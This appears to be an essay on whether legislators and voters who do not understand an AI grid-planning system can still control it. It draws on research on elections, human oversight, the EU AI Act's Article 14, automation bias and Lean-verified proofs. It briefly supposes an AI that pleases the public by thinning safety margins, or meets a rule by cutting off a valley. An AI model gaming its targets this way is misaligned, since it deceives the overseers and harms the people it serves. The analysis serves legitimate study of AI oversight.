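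If nobody else could run the grid, and switching the system off would leave the cities dark for months, the members could still vote for repeal, with one vote each. But the consequences would make that right as unusable in practice as the King's right to refuse a bill, and their authority over the grid would be as nominal as his.

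## Whether uninformed electorates steer governments

Electorates have always made decisions about things they don't understand. If they have still managed to steer their governments, the assembly might be able to steer its power grid in the same way.

The oldest argument that uninformed electorates steer governments is that people can judge results they could not have produced. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that a guest is a better judge of a feast than the cook. The American philosopher John Dewey likewise wrote in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if only a shoemaker can mend it. On this account, members of the assembly can do without reading a grid plan as long as they notice high bills and blackouts and get rid of whoever is responsible.

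Dewey was answering the journalist Walter Lippmann, who doubted that people can judge public affairs the way they judge whether a shoe pinches. In *Public Opinion* (1922), Lippmann argued that people respond to pictures in their heads of a world too large for them to see, and that they get most of these pictures from the news. A grid plan, for example, affects millions of people over decades, and nobody feels all of its effects as the wearer of a shoe does. Lippmann did think the public could be useful in one way, by backing the government when things went well and the opposition when they went badly.

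### Re-electing on results

*Incumbent performance and electoral control* (Ferejohn, 1986) models how much control voters could get by judging officials on results. The voters can't see what officials do, only how well they themselves are faring. They ignore campaign promises, because a politician who has won has no reason to keep them. They set a target for results, re-elect an official who meets it and replace one who doesn't.

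In a simple example, a minister gets 10 units of value from each term in office, counts each term as worth 90 percent of the one before, and can never return once voters remove her. Voters see a result equal to her effort multiplied by the conditions she faces, such as the weather or the price of gas. Conditions are equally likely to take any value from 0 (hopeless) to 1 (ideal). She sees them before she decides how hard to work, and each unit of effort reduces her value by one unit.

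If voters demand a result of 4, keeping office is worth about 12.6 to the incumbent. When conditions are 0.5, she needs 8 units of effort to reach the target, so she does it. When conditions are 0.25, she would need 16, so she does nothing and accepts defeat. She never does more than the target requires, because voters wouldn't reward her for it.

| Target | How often she meets it | Average result per term |
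|---|---|---|
| 0 | always | 0 |
| 1 | 98% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 68% | 2.73 |
| 6 | 38% | 2.31 |
| 8 | 12% | 0.93 |
| 9 or more | never | 0 |

Voters get nothing if they set a target of either 0 or 9. At a target of 9, winning would bring the minister only one more term, worth 9 to her today, and she would have to spend at least 9 to win it even in ideal conditions. She does better to enjoy her present term and leave. The best constant target for voters is about 4.3.

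Ferejohn's solution was a constant target, about 5.2 in this case. In a comment on his paper, Gieczewski and Li (2023) showed that he had overlooked how an easier target later makes office more valuable now, so that officials work harder to keep it. Voters therefore do best to start with a demanding target, about 5.9 here, and let it fall towards 4.0. The minister's chance of meeting it then rises from 50 percent in the first term to about 68 percent. These voters would get more out of their officials than voters who never relaxed the target, even though they would seem to an outsider to be growing complacent.

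Schumpeter and Riker valued elections only as a way to remove rulers. In this model, the threat of removal also gives voters some control over what rulers achieve. This counts as control even on the view that control includes knowledge, because voters can follow the rule "re-elect her if the result is at least 4" without understanding any policy.

But they do need to know roughly what is achievable to tell a target of 4 from a target of 9. This could be a serious problem for the assembly if only the planning system can estimate how low bills could go, because its supplier would have a strong incentive to persuade members that a target of 1 is ambitious.

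Ferejohn also found that voters have more control when office is worth more to its holder, and less when a defeated party can expect to return. If two parties took turns in office, the most the minister would spend to meet a hopelessly high target would fall from 9 to about 4.7. An assembly with only two possible suppliers would have the same difficulty, since the one it dismissed could expect to get the contract back when the other failed.

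### Voters who want different things

So far the voters have all wanted the same thing. Now suppose a country has three regions, each demanding 3 units of benefit for itself, and the minister needs two of them to win. She serves two and ignores the third. The third region would be better off asking for only 2, because she would then serve it in place of one of the others. The region she drops then has reason to ask for less, and so on. Ferejohn proves that the only stable outcome is one where no region demands anything and the minister does nothing.

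Voters who agree to judge an officeholder on the country's total instead of their own share have as much control over her as voters who all want the same thing. But each region will be tempted to vote selfishly, and the regions may disagree about which total to use.

For the grid, the obvious total is the average bill or the average number of hours without power. A plan can keep either average low while one valley has no power for days. The voting rule that gives the public as a whole the most control over the grid therefore gives that valley's residents very little control.

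### Five ballot measures and one cue

The assembly votes on a plan before it takes effect, when there are no results to judge. Californians were in this position in 1988, when they voted on five complicated car insurance measures. The measures did not divide the two main parties, so voters couldn't rely on their party's position to choose. The campaigns spent more than $80 million, most of it from insurers, who channelled some of their money through groups that looked like consumer organisations.

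Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters about what each of five ballot measures would do and which ones the insurance industry supported. The industry's position was a possible cue, a single fact that could stand in for knowledge of the measures. On all five, voters who knew little about the measures but knew the industry's position voted yes or no in almost the same proportions as well-informed voters, who knew both. The two groups differed by at most 2.4 percentage points. Badly informed voters who did not know the industry's position differed from the well-informed group by 8 to 49 points.

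The cue helped because insurers had paid experts to work out how each measure would affect their profits. A driver who wanted cheaper insurance could guess that whatever was good for insurers would be bad for her, so she could vote against anything they supported without reading the measures.

However, Lupia's test of knowledge was too easy. It gave people credit for leaving wrong answers blank, so more than half of those who guessed sensibly would have counted as well informed. Rescoring his data to count only the answers people gave widens the gap for badly informed voters with the cue to between 3 and 8 points. Without the cue, the gap is between 11 and 36 points, so the cue still made a large difference.

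*Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia, 2004) argues that people can learn from someone else's advice only if they believe that the adviser knows something and probably shares their interests. If knowledgeable friends tell the truth and knowledgeable enemies lie, advice from someone equally likely to be either is no better than a coin toss. Penalties for lying, a chance that someone will check, or a cost of speaking can make up for a lack of shared interests. The insurers' position was informative partly because they had to spend millions to promote it. *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (Lupia, 1991) shows that rational voters who lack certain kinds of information can vote for the outcome they like least.

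A later California measure is closer to the assembly's case because it concerned electricity. Proposition 7, in 2008, would have required utilities to get half of their power from renewable sources by 2025. For *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins interviewed 1,002 people leaving polling stations in San Diego. They asked whether people wanted much more renewable energy even if it raised their bills, and later in the interview how they had voted. They also asked about two facts, the 50 percent requirement and the lack of any limit on price rises, and one cue, the power companies' opposition.

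Only 2.4 percent knew all three, and about a third knew none. But knowledge made no measurable difference to whether people voted in line with their stated wishes, and 26 percent voted against those wishes. Of the people who wanted more renewable energy, 64 percent voted for the measure, compared with 12.5 percent of those who didn't.

The result fits poorly with Lupia's account, because voters who knew the cue did no better than those who knew nothing. But it is only weak evidence that knowledge is useless. Some of the groups were tiny, and people may have learned a fact, used it and then forgotten it. Some supporters of renewable energy may also have voted no because they thought the measure was badly written, and Burnett and colleagues suggest that others did so because they were unsure.

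Still, these voters did much better than the members with two buttons, whose wishes made no difference to the outcome. The likely reason is that the ballot paper described the measure as a renewable energy measure and included the 50 percent requirement. Voters had read its purpose a few minutes earlier, even if they couldn't recall the figure. A grid plan might also carry a label, such as "lowers rural bills". But if only the AI system could check whether the label was true, members who relied on the label would be trusting the system.

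Cues have the same limit. Newswise (1998) quotes Lupia and McCubbins as saying that a reasoned choice requires "the ability to predict the consequences of actions", not full information. The insurers had that ability and passed some of it on to drivers through their campaign. Households could learn something in the same way from an aluminium smelter's campaign for a grid plan, but only if the smelter could work out what the plan would do. In the assembly example, nobody in the chamber can work that out, and perhaps nobody outside it can either.

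### The public as a thermostat

People can also steer a government by asking for more or less of something. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, tested whether Americans do this with public spending. If people want a certain level of spending, they should ask for more when it is too low and stop asking once they get it, much as a thermostat turns off the heating when a room is warm. In symbols,

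Δ*R* = Δ*P*\* − Δ*P*,

where *P*\* is the level people want, *P* is the actual level, and *R* is their demand for more. Demand should therefore fall when spending rises, unless people have also come to want a higher level.

Wlezien used yearly surveys that asked whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. He measured demand by subtracting the percentage who said "too much" from the percentage who said "too little", and compared it with the budgets Congress approved between 1977 and 1991. He allowed for changes in what people wanted by tracking, for defence, how much they disliked the Soviet Union and, for social programmes, how they expected the economy to do.

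Each 1 percent increase in the defence budget lowered net demand for more defence spending by 2.7 points. This strong response held at every level of education. For social programmes taken together, the same increase lowered demand by only 0.18 points. When Wlezien looked at five social programmes separately, he found a clear response only to welfare. People seemed to notice when the government cut or expanded social spending as a whole, but not what it did to schools or cities.

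These voters were hardly experts, but their demands moved in the right direction. This was partly because a budget is a single number, so anyone who thinks it is too low knows to ask for more. The assembly could probably make similarly sensible demands about total spending on the grid. It would find this much harder with the rules that decide which town loses power first, since few people would know that the rules had changed.

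The study supports Dewey's shoe less than it might seem to, because Wlezien found no separate response to the money the government actually spent. People responded to what Congress had decided, which they presumably learned from the news, and not to effects they felt themselves. The Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) describes later work by Wlezien and Stuart Soroka, which found that newspapers and television give a good signal of where policy is heading and that the whole public responds to that signal, not just the best-informed people. Lippmann was right that people get their pictures from the news, but in this case the pictures were fairly accurate. For the assembly to work this way, somebody would have to report accurately on what the AI system had changed.

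In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner argue that the pattern fits issues that divide the parties, and that other issues need different models. Whether it fits AI may therefore depend on whether AI comes to divide the parties.

### Whose wishes become policy

Public opinion can steer a government only if the government responds to it. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined whether the American government does. They collected 1,779 survey questions, asked between 1981 and 2002, about proposed changes in national policy, and checked whether the government made each change within four years. They compared the wishes of people with average incomes, people in the top tenth, and organised interest groups.

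When they considered all three at once, the wishes of average citizens made almost no difference, while those of affluent people made a large one. A change supported by only one in five affluent people had about an 18 percent chance of happening, compared with about 45 percent for a change supported by four in five.

Critics pointed out that the middle class and the rich usually want the same things. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Alexander Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) reanalysed the data and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90 percent of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent, a gap that chance alone could easily produce. Peter Enns had argued in 2015 that the two groups' opinions are so similar that policy would end up close to what the middle class wants even if politicians listened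 only to the rich. Gilens replied that such "democracy by coincidence" is not enough.

Gilens's reply matters more for control than for welfare. If politicians listen only to the rich, middle-class voters can get the policies they want without influencing them, and would discover this only when the rich wanted something else. The 185 disagreements are the best evidence on that, and they don't show the rich winning consistently. But they also don't show that middle-class voters caused the outcomes they liked. A proposal may fail because Congress is deadlocked, which gives its opponents what they wanted even if no politician listened to them.

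### Sharks and droughts

Voters who judge officials by results also have to avoid blaming them for things they can't affect. In July 1916, sharks killed four people on or near the New Jersey shore, and holidaymakers fled the resorts. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), compared that November's presidential vote with the vote four years earlier. They estimated that the attacks lowered President Woodrow Wilson's share of the vote by about three percentage points in the beach counties, although he could not have prevented them. They also found that voters across the twentieth century punished the president's party for droughts and floods. They estimated that 2.8 million people voted against Al Gore in 2000 because their states had been too dry or too wet.

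Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall reassessed the shark result in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018). They compared records of every known fatal shark attack in the United States with county results from every presidential election from 1872 to 2012, and found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect shrank when they analysed the 1916 vote in other reasonable ways. They also ran the same test on elections with no shark attacks and found similar "effects" often enough to suggest that the original finding could have been chance.

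Achen and Bartels replied in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered* (2018) that these tests ignored the circumstances of the shark attacks. The 1916 attacks ruined a summer season for towns that depended on tourism, while most attacks in the longer record did not. This is a fair objection to pooling every attack, but it leaves their claim dependent on a few counties in one election. The evidence on droughts covers many more elections and is harder to dismiss.

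Even if voters blame presidents for the weather, they may still have some control. In Ferejohn's model, voters can't tell bad luck from laziness, and at a target of 4 they dismiss the minister in about a third of terms because conditions were too poor for her to try. The threat of dismissal still makes her work the rest of the time. Voters' control weakens, but doesn't disappear, when they react to events that no effort could offset. Suppose that in one election out of three, voters dismiss the incumbent over some disaster, however good her results. If she can't predict which election it will be, extra effort is worth only two thirds as much to her, and the highest target she would ever try to meet falls from 9 to 6.

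### When steering by results works

Voters can steer a government by results only if someone feels the effects of its decisions. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded presidents for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though it estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. Voters could see the relief but not the damage that preparation prevented. Similarly, an AI system that kept bills low by running the power grid with thinner safety margins would please the public until those margins ran out. People can also miss harm that has already happened, as with the chatbot users who gave good ratings to conversations that seemed to have misled them.

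The effects also have to appear while the people responsible still have something to lose. A minister with a 68 percent chance of surviving each election has a 46 percent chance of surviving two. If a grid plan takes ten years to show its faults, she has little reason to worry about them. Ferejohn notes that parties outlast politicians and can discipline them. He also mentions a proposal by the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler to make officials post a bond that they lose if they misbehave. The assembly could do the same with its supplier by holding back part of the payment for ten years and keeping it if there were too many power cuts.

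Voters must also know whom to blame. They have to threaten someone whose effort affects the outcome, though they needn't separate that effort perfectly from luck. When bills rise, the minister can blame the supplier, the supplier can blame the gas market, and both can blame the members who approved the plan. If several AI systems trade electricity with one another, the price may not result from any single decision. An assembly can reduce this problem by making one body answerable for the total bill, whatever the cause, as Ferejohn's voters do with their ministers, but only if that body can change the result.

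Finally, dismissing someone has to make a difference. In Ferejohn's model, challengers don't need better ideas than the incumbent's, because all of the voters' leverage comes from having someone willing to take over. If no other company can run the grid, the supplier has no reason to fear dismissal. The damage must also be repairable. Voters can punish a government for an irreversible mistake, but they can't change course afterwards.

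Some decisions about AI meet all of these conditions. If a city lets an AI system write its bus timetables, passengers will notice late buses within days. They know which agency to blame, and the agency can bring back the old timetable. Passengers could therefore control quite well whether their buses run on time, even if they understand nothing about the software.

Other harms from AI meet almost none of these conditions. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them, and voters cannot later recall the copies. People whom nobody can trace may misuse the model years later. The slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be hard to feel at any particular moment, no single person or group would have caused it, and it might be irreversible by the time voters objected.

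The assembly's grid falls between these cases. Households see their bills every month and notice blackouts immediately, so members could set targets for price and reliability and replace a supplier that missed them, if a rival was ready to take over. Members would then have some control over ordinary prices and reliability even if they never understood a plan, but very little over the risk of a rare national blackout or over a network of lines that will take forty years to replace.

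## Whether people can check AI systems they do not understand

If the effects of a bad decision come too late for voters to punish anyone, somebody has to catch the mistake earlier. Lawmakers usually want human oversight, which means that a person watches the AI system and stops or corrects it when it goes wrong. The engineer who reads grid plans for the assembly would provide this oversight, and so would the members themselves if they could recognise and reject a bad plan.

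### What a supervisor needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. From this they argue that a supervisor is effective only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button gives her this power only if it is connected to the system. Sterz and colleagues call a choice that changes nothing a "pseudo-option". The assembly's vote against a plan would be a pseudo-option if the supplier ran the plan anyway.

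Epistemic access means that a person knows enough about her situation, including which risk is near and which action would avert it, though her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect.

A person overseeing an AI system has self-control if she can choose any available action and carry it out. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles for weeks while nothing happens may find her mind wandering, however hard she tries to concentrate. Sterz and colleagues count this as a loss of self-control.

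A supervisor has fitting intentions when they suit her role. A racist who supervised a university's admissions software could override it to discriminate against applicants it had ranked fairly. Conflicting duties can also do damage, as when a manager has to hire the strongest candidates and also correct the software's unfairness. A minister who supervised the grid system would face a similar conflict in a year when she had promised lower bills.

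Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility by the first three of these conditions, so on their account an effective supervisor is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. If a law appoints a supervisor who can't tell what the system is doing, then she can't reduce the risk and isn't morally responsible for failing to. The members of the assembly are in the same position. They have causal power as long as repeal is realistic, and we can assume that they are sober and mean well, but they lack epistemic access.

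The conditions can be met to different degrees. A member might know enough to notice that a plan left a whole city off the map, and so be an effective supervisor for that mistake but not for others.

### The European rule

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The current text, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 14*, lists five things that the people overseeing a system must be able to do. Sterz and colleagues match these five abilities to their own conditions for effective oversight.

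| Condition | What people must be able to do under Article 14 |
|---|---|
| Causal power and self-control | Refuse to use the system, or override or reverse its output; bring it to a safe halt |
| Epistemic access | Understand what the system can and cannot do and watch for faults; interpret its output correctly |
| Epistemic access and self-control | Stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated advice |
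| Fitting intentions | No direct equivalent |

Heavy fines may improve intentions. Sterz and colleagues also note that the list covers the system's output but leaves out its input. An inspector could interpret a grid plan correctly and still not know that the system had never received data from a cold winter.

The abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and some are much vaguer than others. It is easy to see whether a machine has a stop button, but people could disagree about whether an operator "properly" understands the machine. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A regulator can use a checklist to confirm that the stop button exists, but would need an experiment to find out whether a tired operator would press it in time.

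None of this applies until December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. A regulation of July 2026 amended the Act, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). One reason for the delay was that technical standards were missing, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

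It is also unclear whether Article 14 would cover the assembly's planning system. AI in the electricity supply is high-risk if it is a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives draft examples of what qualifies, including a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns. It excludes a system that forecasts demand. It also excludes one that warns a control centre of a coming outage, partly because that system only adds to the operators' options and they decide what to do.

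A system that determines who loses electricity first in a shortage looks like the included example. But its supplier could point to the excluded example and argue that the system only proposes plans, while elected members decide. If a regulator accepted this argument, the members' uninformed vote would help exempt the system from the rule that somebody must understand it.

Even if Article 14 applied, the company or agency that runs the grid would assign people to the job. The article does not require those people to answer to the assembly.

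### How well people supervise AI advice

Researchers doubted that people could oversee algorithms well long before current AI systems existed. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) compared the oversight called for in 41 policy documents with experimental evidence on how well people provide it. In the experiments, people often accepted wrong outputs and also overrode correct ones. Training and confidence scores helped only sometimes. Green worried that having a human in the loop would make flawed systems look acceptable. He wanted agencies to show evidence that oversight worked, and to get public approval, before they adopted an algorithm.

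Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the habit of accepting a machine's answer instead of searching for oneself. Sterz and colleagues explain that it is most likely when a system works well, because it is then rational to focus on something else. If nothing goes wrong for a while, people may develop what Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called "learned carelessness".

The rarity of dangerous plans makes this worse. Suppose one grid plan in a hundred is dangerous, and an inspector catches 90 percent of the dangerous plans but also flags 5 percent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 plans, she will correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag about 50. After more than five false alarms for every real one, the members may well stop listening to her. If the system improved so that only one plan in a thousand was dangerous, she would raise more than fifty false alarms for every real one.

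Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve the result when the people were better than the system, and to worsen it when the system was better. This is evidence against the hope that ordinary people will correct systems more capable than they are. But most of these experiments measured average accuracy, and a supervisor who lowered it slightly could still be worth having if she prevented a rare disaster such as a national blackout.

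*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o, a language model. Half of the doctors received sound advice on every case. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. All the doctors could ignore the advice and consult other sources. Those given only sound advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given some flawed advice scored 73.3 percent.

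Being misled explains only part of the difference. Nobody worked without advice, so the difference also includes the benefit of good advice, which the second group missed on three cases. The sample was small, and a real adviser would rarely be wrong half the time. Still, these doctors were judging advice in their own field with the facts of each case in front of them, and an assembly member judging a grid plan has neither advantage.

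People can also lose the ability to supervise. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced an AI system to help spot growths in the bowel. The doctors found growths in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or in the doctors' workload may explain part of the drop. If the rest was a loss of skill, it happened within months to specialists who were still doing the work themselves, which is practice that members who only vote on plans don't get.

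People also do not always notice whether an AI system is helping them. Becker and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each one. The programmers believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had made them 19 percent slower. Today's tools are far better, but the programmers' mistake matters because a public that relies on results to control AI has to perceive those results correctly.

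Some people do catch errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied an American child welfare office where a technical fault had given staff some wrong risk scores. The staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They could compare the score with information from the phone call reporting the case and from official records. The Pakistani doctors also had information of their own, so having it doesn't guarantee that people will catch errors. But members who know only what the AI system tells them about a plan can't make such a comparison.

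How well people can check a system also depends on how the work is organised. Sterz and colleagues suggest that supervisors form their own opinion before they see the system's, so that its answer doesn't anchor theirs. This works better for a doctor than for an assembly that could never draw up a grid plan itself. Sterz and colleagues also describe systems that offer a short list of answers, built to include the right one with a chosen probability, and leave the choice to a person. On some tasks, people choose more accurately from the list than from all the possible answers. Making supervisors answerable can backfire, because they may let a doubtful output pass if they have to file a report every time they override the system.

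*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) argues that current rules assume people can already oversee AI systems, instead of helping them develop that ability. It calls for schools, professional courses and adult education to teach people to question AI systems and their own reasons for relying on them. It offers no data on whether this works, and training did not fully protect the Pakistani doctors. A voter with such an education might ask better questions about who tested the grid system, but she still couldn't tell which plan would cause a blackout.

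### Proofs that nobody has followed

So far the supervisor has had to understand the system's work to judge it. But people can sometimes check an answer much more easily than they could have found it. Few people could say which two whole numbers greater than one multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 do, even without understanding or trusting the source of the answer.

Mathematicians have extended this kind of checking to very difficult proofs. People or AI systems can write a proof in Lean, a language that appeared in 2013, and a computer then checks each step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if a step doesn't follow. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck", which arises because no researcher can personally verify everything she relies on.

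AI systems have made that bottleneck much worse. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that an internal AI model had written on 372 mathematical problems. The company said its models had worked for an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). A referee who spent a week on each manuscript would need about fourteen years to read them all.

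OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that two others depended on. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but those three did not. A tired human reader can easily miss a wrong sign, but a proof checker such as Lean would catch it because the next line would no longer follow.

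A mathematician can therefore know that a theorem is true without having followed its proof. But Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts that although he believes results people have verified in Lean, he doesn't *know* they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. He calls believing them "basically an appeal to authority".

He is right that the check rests on trust, although the chain of trust is short. The people who built Lean could have made a mistake, and Xena mentions a bug that let false proofs through. But Lean is a much better authority than a single expert. People use it to check thousands of unrelated proofs, so they have many chances to notice a flaw, and anyone can run a check again.

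Someone who wants to rerun the check independently may need to borrow computing power from the company whose work is being checked. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines. When the mathematician who wrote the Xena post tried to check it, his computer ran out of memory. The check went through after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

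Researchers also want more than a certificate. *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), from the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Every submission to the 2027 conference needs a video in which an author explains the work. In effect, this adds a tracing condition, since somebody has to understand the proof and put their name to it. An author could still recite an explanation written by an AI system, though this is harder to hide from an audience that can ask questions.

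### What still has to be understood

A proof checker establishes that a proof proves a particular statement. Somebody still has to know what the statement means.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that if *n* is a whole number greater than two, then no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

*a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ.

Xena shows a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks correct but is false. It refers to "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the false version as a meaningful statement, though it would not accept any proof of it.

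A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose somebody stated Fermat's Last Theorem only for exponents divisible by four, a case Fermat himself knew how to prove. Lean would accept the proof, and a reader who looked only at the title and the certificate would think Lean had checked the whole theorem.

OpenAI's release contained gaps of this kind, though the company never claimed otherwise. By Xena's count, about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960. But the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, and it took someone who could read both to notice the difference.

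Reading the statement can be a large job in itself. Xena reports that stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, in Lean requires more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom used AI to produce a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large part of algebra. The statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the important ones. He thought Axiom's success in proving the statement was the best evidence that it was right. Presumably a serious mistake in the definitions would have made the theorem false.

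Mathematicians at least agree on what a correct statement would be. The assembly would first have to find one.

### A provable grid

For some aims, a program can check a plan that members do not understand. Engineers commonly require a grid to keep working if any one line fails. If the country has 200 lines, a program can test a plan against this rule by simulating 200 failures, one at a time. Members can understand the rule, and they could resolve to approve only plans that passed. They would then control whether the grid could survive the loss of a line. A certificate that a plan had passed would serve the same purpose as the inspector's green stamp, and members would have good reason to rely on it.

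But a storm can bring down several lines together. There are 19,900 ways to lose two lines out of 200, and more than 1.3 million ways to lose three. A computer could work through those too, but the result of each failure depends on how much electricity people are using, and nobody can prove how cold next January will be. Any proof about a real grid starts from assumptions about weather, demand and equipment, which someone has to judge from evidence.

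People can also misread a requirement written in everyday words. Suppose the assembly demands proof that no connected household will lose power for more than ten hours a year. A plan that permanently cut off an entire valley would pass, because no household there would still be connected. A member who had never asked how the rule defined "connected" would not expect this.

Most aims of public policy never become exact enough for a proof. Voters want fair bills and an unspoilt countryside, for example. Legislators often leave a law vague on purpose so that each side can support it, hoping its own reading will win. To write a statement that a computer could check, they would have to settle the argument they had avoided. They are well placed to do that, since the argument is about what they want and not about engineering. But they would probably ask an AI system to turn their decision into formal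 language, and then somebody would have to check the translation.

A certificate also covers only the properties in the statement. Many plans might pass, and if the AI system chose among them, it would decide everything the statement left out, as with the two plans that met the six-minute target.

### Science without explanations

Scientists often rely on AI systems whose results they can't prove and whose workings they can't follow. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) asks whether these scientists still control their research. He adapts the two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing. In his version, tracking requires a method or instrument to respond to the standards that scientists in the field accept, and tracing requires at least one scientist to be able to follow how it reaches its results. Both conditions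 usually hold when a biologist copies DNA in the laboratory, because she can compare every step with her field's benchmarks and explain how the process produced the sample. On Ratti's account, scientists have more epistemic control the more fully the two conditions hold.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys thinks that machine learning may push people out of the centre of science. A neural network builds its own internal representation of the data. Each feature in it may be spread over many parts of the network, and some features may not match any human concept. Biologists can't translate this representation into terms they know, so they can't tell what the network is responding to. A system that seems to recognise cancer may rely on non-medical information in the images, as the wolf classifier relied on snow.

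Ratti argues that not understanding how a model works matters only for some goals. In cancer research, biologists may want to explain a tumour by showing how its genes and proteins interact. The best models have too many components for anyone to turn them into such an explanation, so for this purpose scientists have lost control. But biologists may also want to use a model to sort tumours into types. They can check the results without knowing how the model works, by comparing its types with clinical and laboratory measurements and seeing whether the groups are stable.

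This is the most useful result for the assembly because it separates the tasks that members could have someone check from those they couldn't. Understanding the system matters most for tasks that can't be checked independently. If the grid system forecasts next winter's demand, anyone can compare the forecast with what happens. But if it predicts that a plan will halve the risk of a national blackout, there may be no measurement to compare the prediction with for forty years.

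Ratti also points out that people make many of the choices that shape an AI system, including which data to use and which mistakes to avoid. Suppose the grid faces twenty real emergencies a year. One warning system raises 25 alarms and catches 19 of the emergencies. Another raises 12 alarms, all real, and misses eight emergencies. The first has better recall and the second has better precision. Which system is better depends on how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm. Members can decide that without knowing anything about neural networks, if someone asks them.

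AI systems can also influence the standards people use to check them. Biologists who adopt machine learning find that it is good at classifying and poor at explaining, and Ratti argues that this pushes them towards questions about classification. The system then meets the field's standards partly because its strengths helped shape them. The same could happen in a legislature. If its AI system is excellent at reducing the average number of minutes without power, and nobody can measure whether a shortage was shared fairly, members may come to judge every plan by the average. The plans would then pass every check, but the public would no longer be paying attention to fairness, which it also wanted.

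### What the public can see

People outside a company or a government can check only what they can see. OpenAI published its manuscripts, so any mathematician could look for errors. Citizens usually learn much less about how their governments test AI systems.

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to the most advanced AI models up to 30 days before their release, the legal publication Lawfare reported that October. In November 2026, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration would not release information about the framework.

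Some secrecy about AI tests is reasonable, because developers could train a model to pass if they had the exact questions, and tests about weapons may contain dangerous details. But an examination board keeps its questions secret and still publishes the syllabus, the pass mark and the results. A government could likewise say which dangers it tests for, what result would stop a release, and how many models have failed.

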